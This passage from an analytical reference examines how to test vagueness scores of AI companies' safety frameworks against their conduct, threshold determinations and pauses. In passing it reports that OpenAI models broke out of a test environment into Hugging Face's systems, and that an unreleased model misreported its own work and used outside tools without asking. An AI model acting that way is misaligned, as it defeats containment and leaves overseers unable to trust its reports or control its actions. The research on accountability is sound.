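A fourfold difference in detection may be too large for accounting fraud, because investigators can hold every company to the same accounting rules, but it seems quite possible for other statements. Sales records can show whether Volvo bought 17% of a supplier's output, but not whether it bought "a significant share". Lawyers who have to prove a statement false will therefore prefer to challenge the precise figure.

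Companies can also influence how easily they are caught. Heyes (1994) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere had found ways to make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check. Vague wording is one of the easiest ways to make a public statement harder to check, and it appeals most to a company that expects to have something to hide. Robinson, Skinner and Wang expect a related response from companies that fear lawsuits over their environmental disclosures. They expect these companies to write more about the future and less about the past, because readers find statements about the future harder to verify.

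### When the wording defines the violation

Perfect detection would not solve the problem for promises, because the wording of a promise determines what would break it, whereas accounting rules determine whether a company's accounts are false. Suppose 100 companies each promise to test every new product for at least 30 days before selling it, and another 100 promise "appropriate testing". Ten companies in the first group and 20 in the second test a product for less than 30 days, and two of those 20 do no testing at all.

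A complete record would show ten broken promises in the first group and perhaps two in the second, because a company that tested for ten days could argue that ten days was appropriate. The companies with the vague promise behaved worse but broke fewer promises. If they had promised only to "consider whether testing is needed", even the two that did no testing might have kept their word.

Vagueness therefore lowers the recorded violation rate in two ways, because fewer kinds of conduct count as violations and outsiders have more difficulty proving those that do. A company that replaces a vague promise with a precise one risks more recorded violations even if its conduct does not change. An AI developer that replaced "sufficient" safeguards with a numerical threshold would take the same risk.

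Researchers can still use a count of broken promises to compare companies that made the same promise, or to compare one company's conduct before and after it changed its wording. But when companies made different promises, the count partly measures how much each one promised.

### Measuring conduct independently of the document

The most direct remedy is to choose an outcome that does not depend on what the company wrote. In the testing example, a researcher could record how many days each company tested its product, whatever it had promised. The count would then be 10 companies against 20, in the right order. The studies of climate and diversity disclosures do this by measuring emissions and staffing.

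This, however, tests whether vague companies behave worse, not whether they keep their word less often. A company that promises ten days of testing and then tests for ten days has been precise and honest, but it would fail a 30-day standard. Researchers who care about both questions need to record conduct and promises separately. They should also set the standard before reading the documents, because otherwise they are likely to take it from the more precise companies' statements.

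### Inspecting every company equally

An independent standard does not help if outsiders learn about some companies' conduct and not others'. Inspecting every company, or a random sample, with equal effort does not guarantee equal detection. SEC staff regularly review every listed company, yet they raised fewer questions about standardized text. Cazier and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at companies that had received some kind of comment letter that year, which meant the staff had reviewed their filings.

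Inspectors who work from a company's own document will have the same difficulty. A specific document gives them a list of things to check, while a vague one leaves them to work out what the company meant. To inspect companies equally, they need a common list of questions and equal access to internal records. It would also help if some inspectors had not seen the document.

Inspectors also differ from one another. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, studied audits from a US tax authority program to measure evasion. He estimated that the average examiner found only about half of the evaded income. Some examiners found much more than others, and these differences explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as the taxpayers' characteristics. If the better examiners had handled mostly one group of taxpayers, that group would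 have appeared less honest than it was.

### Estimating detection separately

If equal inspection is impossible, a statistical model can try to separate violations from detection. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, gave this approach its name. The simplest version has two equations. One gives each company's probability of a violation, *v*, based on characteristics such as its size or the wording of its document. The other gives the probability that someone detects a violation if there is one, *d*, based on factors such as who inspects the company. A company can have a clean record because it committed no violation or because nobody detected the one it committed:

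probability of a clean record = (1 − *v*) + *v*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *vd*

For the specific companies in the invented example, this is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94, which matches the 94 clean records. The researcher then looks for the two equations that make the observed pattern of clean and recorded companies most likely. Unlike an ordinary analysis, this method does not treat a clean record as proof of innocence.

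The data show only the product of *v* and *d*. A recorded rate of 6% could mean that 10% of companies commit violations and 60% of those come to light, or that 6% commit them and all come to light. Telling these apart requires a variable that affects detection but not violations, and in the tax audits this can be the examiner. If two examiners receive similar returns, and one finds evasion on six in a hundred while the other finds it on three, the second presumably detects half as many cases. But the first could still be catching 60% of evaders or all of them. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about the shape of the statistical distributions, so Feinstein advises caution about the absolute detection rates.

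His 1991 model is more realistic than the simple version because it allows for an examiner finding part of the evasion on a return. For 1985, it implies that total evasion was 1.96 times the detected amount, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.49. Even if all the assumptions are correct, the average detection rate could therefore have been from about 41% to 68%.

Feinstein's basic model assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none, which Feinstein notes agrees with the tax authority's "folklore". This assumption is harder to accept for corporate promises, since a critic and a company may sincerely disagree about what "appropriate" requires. The model also assumes that the unobserved causes of evasion are unrelated to the unobserved causes of detection. Feinstein relaxes this second assumption in an extension. This is useful because someone who plans to cheat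 will often take steps to hide it.

This method is especially hard to apply to a vagueness score, because vagueness may affect both *v* and *d*. The researcher needs a period of outside scrutiny that did not depend on the companies' wording or conduct, like the search through Arthur Andersen's former clients. Suppose such scrutiny raised the detection rate to 90% for both groups in the invented example. The specific companies' recorded violations would rise from 6 to 9 and the vague companies' from 3 to 18, showing that the vague companies had behaved worse. If the scrutiny raised the vague companies' detection rate only to 30% and left the other rate at 60%, both groups would show six violations. The researcher could not tell from the data alone whether the groups behaved alike or the vague companies were still hiding more.

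The model also does not define what counts as a violation. The researcher has to do that, using a standard that applies to every company, before estimating how many violations went undetected. If *v* is instead the probability that a company breaks its own promise, a vaguer promise lowers *v* by definition, and even a perfect estimate of *v* would make companies with vague promises look better.

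## Existing scores of AI safety frameworks

Several groups already grade AI companies' safety frameworks or the companies themselves, so a researcher can test an existing score instead of inventing one. But the grades measure different things, and some include the same conduct that a validation study would use as its outcome.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has published detailed ratings of AI safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rates the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies made the same promise but published nothing, so they have no score. A validation study based on these ratings would leave them out, much as a study of climate targets might leave out companies whose targets disappeared.

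The ratings use 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it addresses with little information, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment.

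Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard. Small differences between companies mean little. If all criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score on one criterion from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to its total, so three such changes could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI (33%).

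Vague wording lowers a company's score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell whether it has kept its word. This is plausible, but they based it on reading the documents, and nobody tried to predict a decision. Researchers could test this by giving several readers the same framework and a hypothetical test result, then checking whether they agree on what the company has to do next.

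The overall score still depends on how many subjects a framework covers, so it doesn't measure vagueness alone. Suppose two frameworks are rated on four equally weighted criteria. The first covers one criterion excellently (90%) and ignores the other three, so it averages 22.5%. The second has a few vague sentences on each criterion (25%) and averages 25%, so it ranks higher. SaferAI published its reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. A researcher could therefore exclude the criteria that a framework ignores and rate only the vagueness of the rest.

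Two researchers produced the first ratings, each covering different dimensions, and two others reviewed all of them. The team then revised the ratings until few disagreements remained. This should make the ratings consistent, but it doesn't show how closely independent raters would have agreed. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The published method includes no test of its scores against later events. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed commitments and then ignore them, an error that such a test would reveal.

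### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies in six domains, covering 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave them evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Five of the companies had also answered a survey. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. These are the overall results and three of the domains:

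| Company | Overall | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
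| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Only the Safety Frameworks domain is mainly about text, and it makes up a sixth of the overall score. Risk Assessment covers the tests companies actually carry out. Current Harms covers results, such as models' performance on safety benchmarks, as well as safety incidents and military use. The remaining domains (Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing) mix text and conduct. Governance, for example, includes the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and its record with whistleblowers.

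The overall grade therefore can't be tested properly against conduct. Past safety incidents lower the grade, so if it predicted next year's incidents, this might only mean that companies with past incidents tend to have more. A researcher should use the Safety Frameworks grade alone, although even that doesn't depend only on the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework and still received a D−, only one step below xAI, which has published one. The Future of Life Institute says the two companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

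In the table, no company that scores higher than another on Safety Frameworks scores lower on Risk Assessment, so better documents seem to go with better testing. This agreement doesn't validate the framework scores, because members of the same panel graded both domains at the same time, and an expert who admires a company's testing may read its framework more generously. Larger companies also have more staff for both writing frameworks and testing. Framework scores match Current Harms scores less closely, since Meta and xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on frameworks but worse on harms.

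The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed. SaferAI's scores are only a weak check on the Safety Frameworks grades, because the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. This overlap partly explains why the two rank the five companies they have in common in nearly the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind swapped. The frameworks also changed between the two assessments. For example, SaferAI's paper rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before version 3.0 removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

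The institute also concludes that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on a contrast between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies act. This is a reason to test the frameworks against conduct, but the panel did not do so.

### Conduct under the White House commitments

A score for conduct alone would be more useful as an outcome measure. In 2023, fifteen AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company uses outside testers and whether it has a program to detect insider threats. A company scores 1 on an indicator if its own publications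 show that it has done what it committed to, and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The 16 companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and 11 of them scored 0 in that category.

The companies all signed nearly the same text, so their promises were about equally precise and none could improve its score by promising less. But the text is often vague. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which leaves a lot to the scorer's judgment.

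The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They note that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could therefore protect its model weights well, say nothing about it for security reasons, and score 0.

Suppose two groups of companies each keep 70% of their commitments. The first group publishes evidence for 90% of the commitments it keeps, and the second for 50%. If only commitments with published evidence count as kept, the first group scores 63% and the second 35%, although they behaved equally well. If the more open companies also write more precise frameworks, a vagueness score would seem to predict conduct when it only predicts openness.

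Secrecy therefore makes a company look worse when the researcher demands evidence of compliance, but better when the researcher relies on records of violations. A vagueness score would be much more convincing if it predicted worse conduct on both measures rather than just one.

The existing scores can't provide this test because, for most of the companies with both kinds of score, the conduct that was scored came before the framework. Wang and colleagues scored conduct using evidence up to the end of 2024. Eight of their companies also appear in SaferAI's ratings, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by then. Someone would have to score the companies' conduct again using later evidence.

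A repeat would also need to account for the type of company. The six companies with the highest scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. Wang and colleagues note that some commitments do not fit other signatories well. For example, the promise to protect model weights is a poor fit for companies that mostly do not develop models. Their scorers made the criteria more specific as disagreements arose, which helps consistency but, as with SaferAI, is not the same as having two people score everything independently.

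### Ratings of individual commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest that 2026 research comes to a direct vagueness score. It compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and follows 710 commitments from one version to the next. It places each commitment on a scale of obligation, with "must", "will" and present-tense descriptions of practice at the top, followed by "aim to", then "may" or "consider", and finally recommendations. It also records whether the new version changed the scope, the threshold, the person or body responsible, what gets disclosed, or the consequence.

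Developers made material changes to 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. A commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer. Microsoft once promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve, which is weaker but about equally precise. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording is vaguer but not obviously weaker, since the company could apply it either more or less strictly. Zhu counts both changes as weakening. A researcher could use the published data to build a vagueness score, but would have to separate changes in vagueness from changes in strength.

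Of the four, this coding also has the best-documented agreement between raters, but the raters are language models. Anthropic's Claude produced the first coding with Zhu, who then settled the difficult cases. Two other Claude models independently coded a sample of fifty commitments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the final codes was 0.92 on how each commitment had changed, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, and here they were partly rating their own developer's policy. Zhu says the most consequential limitation is the lack of a second human coder. The study also does not test the codes against what the companies did.

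A version number is also not enough to identify a text. In Zhu's collection, there are nine cases where a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta used such a replacement to narrow its framework's scope from models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that would exceed them. A researcher needs to keep a copy of the exact file each rater scored.

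### Voluntary and legal documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published two documents that could count as their safety framework. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025. OpenAI has a voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it has designated as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) calls the voluntary policy "the foundation" of its approach and says the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of that policy to specific regulatory obligations.

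The choice between OpenAI's voluntary policy and its legal document can change the score considerably. Both describe, in nearly the same words, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The policy calls this capability "Critical", and the legal document calls it "Tier 3". They differ in what happens once a model reaches it.

The table below gives vagueness scores for the two rules. Each question gets 0 if the text answers it, 1 if it partly does, and 2 if it leaves the question open. The scores are only illustrative.

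| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| When does the duty begin? | When a model reaches the Critical capability (1) | When remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" (2) |
| What must OpenAI do? | "Halt further development" (0) | Not deploy the model (0) |
| When does the duty end? | When OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard" (1) | When added safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" (2) |
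| Total out of 6 | 2 | 4 |

The rule in the legal document is twice as vague on this scale. It is also weaker, because OpenAI could keep developing a model that it does not deploy. The legal document allows development to continue if the remaining risk is acceptable, but never requires it to stop if the risk is not. The vagueness score does not reflect this difference in strength, since "do not deploy" is as clear an instruction as "halt further development". A specificity score would be 0 for both rules, so it would not reflect the difference in vagueness or in strength.

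Another rater could reasonably score the voluntary rule lower. OpenAI itself decides what the "Critical standard" is, and the instruction to halt appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". A rater who takes that heading literally might not count the instruction as a firm promise.

The legal document is more exact than the voluntary policy in some places. The voluntary policy counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The legal document sets much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. In it, OpenAI also promises to publish a record of material changes within 30 days. SB 53 requires that deadline, so a score that rewards it partly credits OpenAI for repeating the law. Rating whole documents could therefore produce a different ranking from rating the promises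 that matter most.

Anthropic's documents show that a statement can be less vague in one way and more vague in another. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security and said it expected these to include a sampling-based audit and independent testing by expert attackers. According to Zhu, the closest counterpart in the July 2026 version of the compliance framework says that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The newer sentence is firmer because it describes what Anthropic does instead of what it expects to plan. But it gives less detail about the review, and "regularly" could mean monthly or yearly. The compliance framework would therefore score higher if the score were based on verbs, but lower if it were based on the content of the audit.

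Stelling and colleagues scored only the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. That makes sense for comparing risk management, but a validation should use the document that matches the outcome. If the outcome is a penalty under SB 53, the researcher should score the document the company has designated under that law. If the outcome is a threshold determination, the voluntary policy may be the right one. For example, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, under its Preparedness Framework, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

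Combining the two documents and keeping the more precise version of each promise would be a mistake, because OpenAI would get credit for the promise to halt development, which is not in the document it has designated under SB 53. The two documents are not fully separate, since the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. Still, scoring them separately would at least show how much the result depends on which one is used. In Zhu's collection, only Anthropic and OpenAI have companion documents of this kind, so the choice affects how they compare with every other developer.

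## Threshold determinations and pauses as outcome data

The strongest promises in a safety framework apply only after the developer decides that a model has reached, or may have reached, a dangerous capability. These threshold determinations, and the pauses that sometimes follow, are the most direct evidence of what a framework makes a developer do. Several are public and dated, mostly in the developers' own words.

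### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having reached this threshold if it could not show otherwise. Anthropic had ruled out the capability for every earlier model but decided it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. It tightened its security against theft of the model's weights and added protections against weapons-related requests. The determination and the release came on the same day, so the record shows no pause.

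Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one as an early warning. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, and it released the model.

A developer also has to decide whether a model needs a new assessment. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google's framework commits it to one when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that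 Google had also run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, from which Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these issues, and the inference could be wrong. Whichever account is right, a researcher who collected only published determinations would have no separate entry for the updated Deep Think.

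### OpenAI and Astra

The fullest record concerns Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems, as described earlier, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

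The framework has three rules that could apply to such a model:

- If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.
- If a model has reached Critical or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the model needs additional safeguards during development.
- If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before making a formal determination.

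On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its response overlapped with its response to a recent incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The later entries below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

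| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had decided | What OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Astra might be Critical | Paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Astra might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | New requirements were in place for the large run | Restarted that run |
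| September 1 | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Announced the coming release; still held back some smaller experimental runs |
| September 3 | No change | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The word "pause" covers several things here. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries tasks and earns rewards) on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The large run that stayed on hold longer was for future versions of Astra, so it did not delay the version released on September 3. Work on Astra never stopped entirely. On August 18, some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety work to the new environments first.

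OpenAI's rule requires it to halt development after a Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced the rating and its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post, so by its own timetable there was no period in which the rule required a halt. For the 25 days before the post, Astra was only a model that might be Critical, and the halt rule does not mention such models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, which fits the rule on additional safeguards better than the rule on halting.

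OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on August 18. Two weeks later, it rated Astra by the same two conditions as before. This was hardly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but anyone who relied on that statement would have predicted the order of events wrongly.

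OpenAI published substantial evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The framework mentions performance levels, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The September 1 post gives none, so outsiders can't tell what performance OpenAI counted as reaching the threshold.

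The rating was also made only under the voluntary policy. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI gave Astra no risk tier under its designated SB 53 framework.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't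 quite meet the bar" for safety.

It is harder to say which part of the framework applied. The Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for dishonesty. It does list "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception among the evidence OpenAI might cite to argue that a model is safe enough. If that was the relevant part, OpenAI tried to make that argument and could not. But neither of Jain's reasons was a threshold determination, and the framework has no numerical standard that the model failed to meet. Someone who had only read the framework would have had little basis for predicting the decision.

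### Why a determination is weak ground truth

In all of these cases, the company wrote the threshold, ran the decisive tests, judged the results and would have borne the burden of a positive finding. That burden can be heavy. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

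Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the capabilities in question. Finding that they did could have required a slowdown, which would have been commercially devastating while competitors kept building. Karnofsky also said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

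The admission is more convincing than the reassurance, since a designer of the policy had little to gain from it, while we would expect an insider to offer the reassurance whether or not it was true. Even if the reassurance is true, the record may still be biased. Suppose a developer assesses ten borderline models, and a fair judge could go either way on each. If the developer decides every time that the model has not reached the threshold, each decision is reasonable, but a fair judge who was equally likely to go either way would produce that result only about once in a thousand times.

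A vague threshold leaves more room for such calls, so the bias in the record is likely to be related to vagueness, which is what the score measures. In the invented example below, two groups of developers each build ten models that are actually dangerous.

| | Precise thresholds | Vague thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 10 | 10 |
| Models the developers declare dangerous | 8 | 4 |
| Declared models that get the promised safeguards | 7 | 4 |
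| Promises kept, according to the record | 7 of 8 (88%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Dangerous models with safeguards | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The developers with vague thresholds have safeguards on fewer than half of their dangerous models, but they have a perfect record of keeping their promises if the threshold determinations are taken as correct. A researcher who accepted those determinations would conclude that developers with vague thresholds keep their promises more often.

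Positive determinations deserve more trust than negative ones, because a company seldom announces a burdensome problem that it doesn't believe it has. How much more trust they deserve depends on timing. When Anthropic announced its determination on Claude Opus 4, the safeguards were ready and the model was going on sale, so a positive finding was much less of a burden. OpenAI's September 1 rating is similar, but its August 7 statement came before the safeguards were ready and caused real delays, so the earlier statement is better evidence. A frightening rating also has some commercial value, because customers learn from it how capable the product is. OpenAI advertised Astra as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity, among other things. I doubt that this benefit outweighed weeks of delay, but it is a reason not to assume that every positive finding goes against the company's interest.

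### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. One stated reason was the pressure that Karnofsky described. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave another, telling *Time* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

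Anthropic's reasons are not obviously bad. A pause by one company may do little for safety if the others carry on, and a rule that tempts a company to understate its models' capabilities has its own drawback. If the new version reduces that temptation, Anthropic's later determinations may be more honest than its earlier ones.

For a validation study, though, the change removes an outcome. Under version 2.2, failing to pause when the policy required it would have broken a promise, but under version 3.0 the same conduct would not. This resembles the climate targets that disappeared before their deadline, except that Anthropic withdrew its promise openly. A researcher who compared Anthropic's record before and after February 2026 could find fewer broken promises afterwards even if its conduct had not improved. Researchers should therefore record the withdrawal as a separate outcome, with its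 date and stated reasons, because otherwise Anthropic drops out of the group of companies whose pause commitments can be tested.

### Why pauses are hard to interpret

Counting pauses would mostly rank companies by how advanced their models are, even though a pause seems more solid than a determination because it is something a company does. A company can only pause in response to a dangerous model if it has one. A developer whose models are well behind the leaders' may go years without an occasion to pause, and its clean record is no evidence about its framework. Pauses should be compared with occasions for a pause, but the main record of those occasions is the companies' own determinations, so the comparison has all the faults of those determinations.

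Companies can also pause for reasons unrelated to their safety frameworks. OpenAI's explanation of its two-week pause changed slightly between August and September. The August 18 post gives both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as background to the slowdown. The September 1 post says that the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure, and it doesn't mention Astra's capabilities as a cause. The incident alone would have given even a company without a safety framework good reason to stop and repair its security. Counting the two weeks as compliance with the Preparedness Framework may therefore credit the framework for an emergency repair.

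The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same problem in a milder form. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, and Jain's reasons are specific enough to be believable. But OpenAI was also turning its attention to future models that it expected to be more capable, so it gave up less by canceling this one. Users also do not want an agent that misreports its own work, so safety and product quality were both reasons to cancel. These facts don't make the safety reasons false, but they make the decision weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and revenue clearly conflicted.

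Outcome data will also miss pauses that companies never disclose, such as when a company quietly abandons a model after a worrying test. Fortune (2026) reports that another unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Shutting down a model is more drastic than pausing its training, yet OpenAI has not publicly named this one, so a dataset would have to record it as an unnamed model without a capability rating. We know about it only because the incident became public.

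The broader evidence on companies' responses is also limited. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how companies responded when outside evaluators found problems in their models. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. As with the White House commitments, some of those companies may have acted without saying so.

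Even well-documented pauses lack a standard measure of size. OpenAI wrote of "certain" training runs and a "significant number" of workloads without saying how many there were in total. A dataset would record a two-week pause whether a company had paused 10% or 90% of the work on a model.

### Asking readers to predict the company's response

Even if determinations and pauses don't by themselves prove good conduct, they can still serve as events to predict. SaferAI's raters argued that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide. This reference proposes the following test of that claim, which is not an established method.

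A researcher chooses a determination and prepares a short statement of what the company knew just before it decided how to respond. Independent readers get this statement and the version of the framework then in force. They state separately what the framework requires the company to do and what they predict it will do. A control group gets the same statement without the framework and only predicts what the company will do. People who make no predictions score the relevant passages for vagueness.

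If the vagueness score works, readers should agree less about what vaguer frameworks require, and reading those frameworks should improve their predictions less over the control group's. The control group is essential because some companies are easy to predict without any document. Readers who correctly predict that a company will release its model on schedule may know only that it always has.

Keeping the two questions separate also helps distinguish vague text from noncompliance. If nearly all readers agree on what the framework requires and the company does something else, the text was clear and the company may have broken it. When readers can't agree on what it requires, as in the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, there may be no clear answer to whether the company complied.

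Astra on August 7 makes a good example. The statement of facts would say that internal tests had shown large advances in cyber capability, that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, and that other OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face. Readers would then choose among three responses, each with some support in the framework:

- OpenAI halts all further development of Astra. This reading applies the rule for Critical models to a model that might be one.
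- OpenAI pauses only the work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements. This follows from the rule that models forecast to reach Critical need additional safeguards during development.
- OpenAI carries on with all its work while it prepares safeguards. This follows from the rule for models that appear likely to cross a threshold.

OpenAI chose the second. Suppose that, of ten readers, four predict the first response, three the second and three the third. Ten readers make 45 pairs, and 12 of those pairs (27%) agree. Three of the ten predictions are correct, which is about what random guessing would achieve. If three of ten readers in the control group are also correct, the framework has not improved accuracy.

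Suppose the framework had instead said, "If we cannot rule out Critical, we will suspend all work on the model that does not meet the controls listed below." Perhaps nine of the ten readers would then predict the second response. If so, 36 of the 45 pairs would agree (80%), and the framework would have raised accuracy from 30% to 90%. These numbers are invented, but the difference in wording is real. Anthropic's policy did have a rule for a capability Anthropic could not rule out, so readers should agree more about Claude Opus 4 than about Astra, though the test could prove this prediction wrong.

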